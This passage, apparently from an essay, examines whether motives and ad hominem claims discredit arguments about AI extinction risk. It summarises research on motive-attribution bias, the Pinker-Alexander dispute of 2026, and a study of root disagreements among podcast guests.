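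One way to test the theory that AI companies spread fear for profit is to look at evidence that doesn't depend on trusting what a company says now. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 10 per cent or more. He also found a 62-page record of a debate from October 2013 in which Amodei, who didn't yet work in technology, discussed the danger with Yudkowsky and others.

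The same essay contains a less useful remark. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. Alexander reports that Hinton and Bengio now campaign about the danger, and adds in brackets that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried. He is clearly hinting that LeCun's business interest influences his view, but this doesn't answer any of LeCun's reasons.

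Other writers have examined whole movements. Many early warnings about AI came from the rationalist community. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, accuses that community of fostering abusive experiments and race science, and asks why the public should trust its alumni about AI. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups are, for their own purposes, promoting people who call such warnings a paid influence campaign.

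The table shows what some of these arguments can and can't support.

| Argument about a person or group | A fair reason to | Not a reason to |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies may profit from fear | Want more than their leaders' word | Think that AI is safe |
| Rationalist groups have an ugly history (Duncan) | Be wary of giving their alumni unchecked authority | Reject their arguments about controlling AI |
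| Industry insiders promote critics of AI safety (Johnston) | Doubt that the backlash is spontaneous | Think that the critics are wrong |
| LeCun runs an AI company (Alexander) | Want more than his reassurance | Ignore his arguments |
| People who side with humans are "speciesists" (Page) | Ask them to justify the preference | Think that the preference is wrong |
| Amodei couldn't afford to admit supporting a handover (Williams) | Give his denial little weight | Conclude that he supports one |
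| A leader wants machines to succeed humanity | Keep him away from superintelligence | Think that AI will kill everyone |

### How people misread their opponents

People tend to misjudge their opponents' motives in predictable ways. Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, asked 285 American Democrats and Republicans why either their own party or the opposing one engaged in conflict. Those asked about their own party rated love of its own side as a stronger motive (4.47 on average) than hatred of the other side (3.63). Those asked about the opposing party rated hatred higher (4.56) than love (3.53). The effect was large, accounting for about 23 per cent of the variation in the answers after setting aside the other effects in the analysis.

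The researchers found a similar pattern when they asked 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians why people on each side supported violence. Both groups thought hatred motivated the other side more than love did. Israelis thought their own side acted much more from love than from hatred, whereas Palestinians rated the two motives almost equally for their own side. In a separate sample of 498 Israelis, those who more strongly attributed Palestinian violence to hatred were somewhat less willing to negotiate (a correlation of −0.23).

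In a final experiment, with 331 American partisans, the researchers offered some of them money for judging the other party accurately. Without the offer, people rated the other party's hatred at 5.27 and its love at 3.89. With it, the ratings were 4.35 and 4.70, reversing the usual pattern. People could evidently imagine kinder motives when they had a reason to try, although the offer may also have made them suspect that their first answer was wrong. The study didn't measure anyone's real motives, and Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency in people's answers, not necessarily an error.

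Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, found the same pattern in 635 American partisans and then in another 641. By the same measure, it accounted for about 26 per cent of the variation each time, and for 32 per cent among the 500 people whose answers they analysed again three months later. They hadn't registered their plans in advance, so they could have chosen whichever analysis looked best. People who felt more threatened by the other party judged its motives more harshly, but didn't view their own party any differently. If disputes about AI work the same way, the people most afraid of extinction will be the most inclined to think that AI leaders want it.

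*The disparity between the actual and assumed power of self-interest* (Miller and Ratner, 1998) reports that people also overestimate the power of self-interest. Brick, Fillon and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the paper's studies, with plans registered in advance, on 800 Americans and 799 Britons. In one, participants said whether they would give blood with or without payment, and estimated how other people would answer. In the other, smokers and non-smokers gave their opinions on smoking policy and guessed each other's.

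People in both samples thought self-interest mattered more than it did. *Self-interest Is Overestimated* reports the error in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary. The error was moderate for blood donation (0.59 and 0.57) and large for smoking policy (0.75 and 0.84). Critics who assume that a warning about AI must be a sales pitch may be making the same mistake, although a founder with billions of dollars at stake has a much stronger temptation than a blood donor.

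In *"Naive cynicism" in everyday theories of responsibility assessment*, Kruger and Gilovich (1999) asked married couples, video game players, debaters and darts players to divide up the responsibility for good and bad things they had done together, and to predict how the others would divide it. Spouses, for example, tended to claim too much of both the credit and the blame, but expected their partners to claim too much credit and too little blame. If married people are this cynical about each other, strangers who argue about AI online are unlikely to be fairer.

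These results describe tendencies, so they don't clear any particular person. People in a town may greatly overestimate how many shopkeepers cheat their customers, and the local butcher may still be cheating his. The research is a good reason to start with a lower probability that a given leader has a sinister motive, but it doesn't weaken the evidence about that leader. In Brockman's case, that evidence includes private notes in which he asked himself what would take him to a billion dollars.

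### Pinker against Alexander

In the autumn of 2026 Scott Alexander and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker quarrelled in public about whether AI is likely to kill everyone. Neither man runs an AI company. Their letters mix serious arguments about AI with complaints about each other.

On 20 September Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate. He accused Pinker of saying, or promoting others who said, that people fear AI only because they are male, and that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined the debate, calling such events a spectator sport. He denied ever calling Alexander names, but still thought most of the extinction scenarios preposterous. He wrote that attacking an idea shouldn't be confused with attacking a person.

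Pinker's distinction is correct, and the remarks Alexander listed would be plain ad hominems. The accusation and the denial could both be true, though, because someone can spread insults about a group without personally insulting any member of it.

Pinker's own earlier criticism was mostly about reasoning. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him saying that people who worry about extinction from AI share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruism movements. The remark about membership is only guilt by association, but the habit he described, building long chains of dubious assumptions, is fair to criticise. If a conclusion needs five independent assumptions, each 80 per cent likely, the chance that all five are true is only 33 per cent.

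Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable". He promised to answer Pinker's arguments first and attack his honour afterwards, the order that Lewis recommended. But in an older essay, quoted in the online collection *Steven Pinker*, Alexander told readers not to worry about whether they respected Pinker, and to treat him as a "black box" whose ideas they could evaluate one at a time.

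#### The argument about intelligence

Pinker argues that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that can rise from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that AI will eventually overtake humans. He adds that the models best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and at forecasting, often without special training in those skills.

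Alexander has so far been more accurate than Pinker about the pace of progress. He recalls that in 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome GPT-3's failures at very simple arithmetic. Four years later AI was proving famous theorems. Pinker still has a point about experiments, because even a brilliant chemist has to run some tests to learn whether a new drug works. But a machine that has to run experiments could become much more capable than we are.

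Even if Alexander is right about all this, he would need further arguments to show that a superintelligence would want to harm us. In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, Shermer (2026) lists questions for a podcast with Pinker, including whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power, and the answer to that does not depend on either man's honour.

Pinker's record as a forecaster is a fairer target. His failed predictions are a good reason not to rely on his next one, though they don't refute his theory of intelligence. Pinker (2026) made a similar argument in return. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, published on 23 November, opens with "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander co-wrote, and remarks that 2027 was only about six weeks away. But in the passage Pinker quotes, the AI kills everyone in mid-2030, so that forecast was not yet due. Alexander and his co-authors had named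 2027 as the most likely year for AI to surpass humans, but their median estimates were later.

The two men may be closer on policy than they sound. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, Robbins (2026) observes that both consider AI dangerous and think governments should regulate it but not ban it.

### Where arguments about AI risk diverge

Pinker and Alexander disagree mainly about how AI works and what it will do, and a much larger comparison found the same pattern. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. It used AI models to break guests' arguments about AI into premises, including some left unstated. The models then compared optimists with pessimists to find root disagreements, those that don't depend on any other disagreement between the two speakers.

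On extinction and similar catastrophes, they found 7,526 pairs of arguments whose conclusions contradicted each other. On average, 40.1 per cent of the root disagreements in a pair were about causes and effects, 25.7 per cent about forecasts, 19.0 per cent about present facts and 11.1 per cent about values. Forecasts made up 10.7 per cent of the premises, so their share of the root disagreements was more than twice their share of the premises.

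LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy have a typical disagreement. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee control of a machine that rewrites itself and that there would be no second chance if control failed.

The guests of one podcast aren't a fair sample of everyone who argues about AI, and AI models made the classifications. Two human reviewers checked the extraction of 200 arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they didn't check the classifications. Still, the results suggest that optimists and pessimists about AI risk are seldom arguing about whether humanity should survive.

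Koçak and colleagues studied the reasons people gave in public and make no claim about why anyone gave them, so their analysis is much less informative about hidden motives. A guest who secretly looked forward to our replacement could make the same optimistic forecast as LeCun, and the analysis would classify both arguments the same way.
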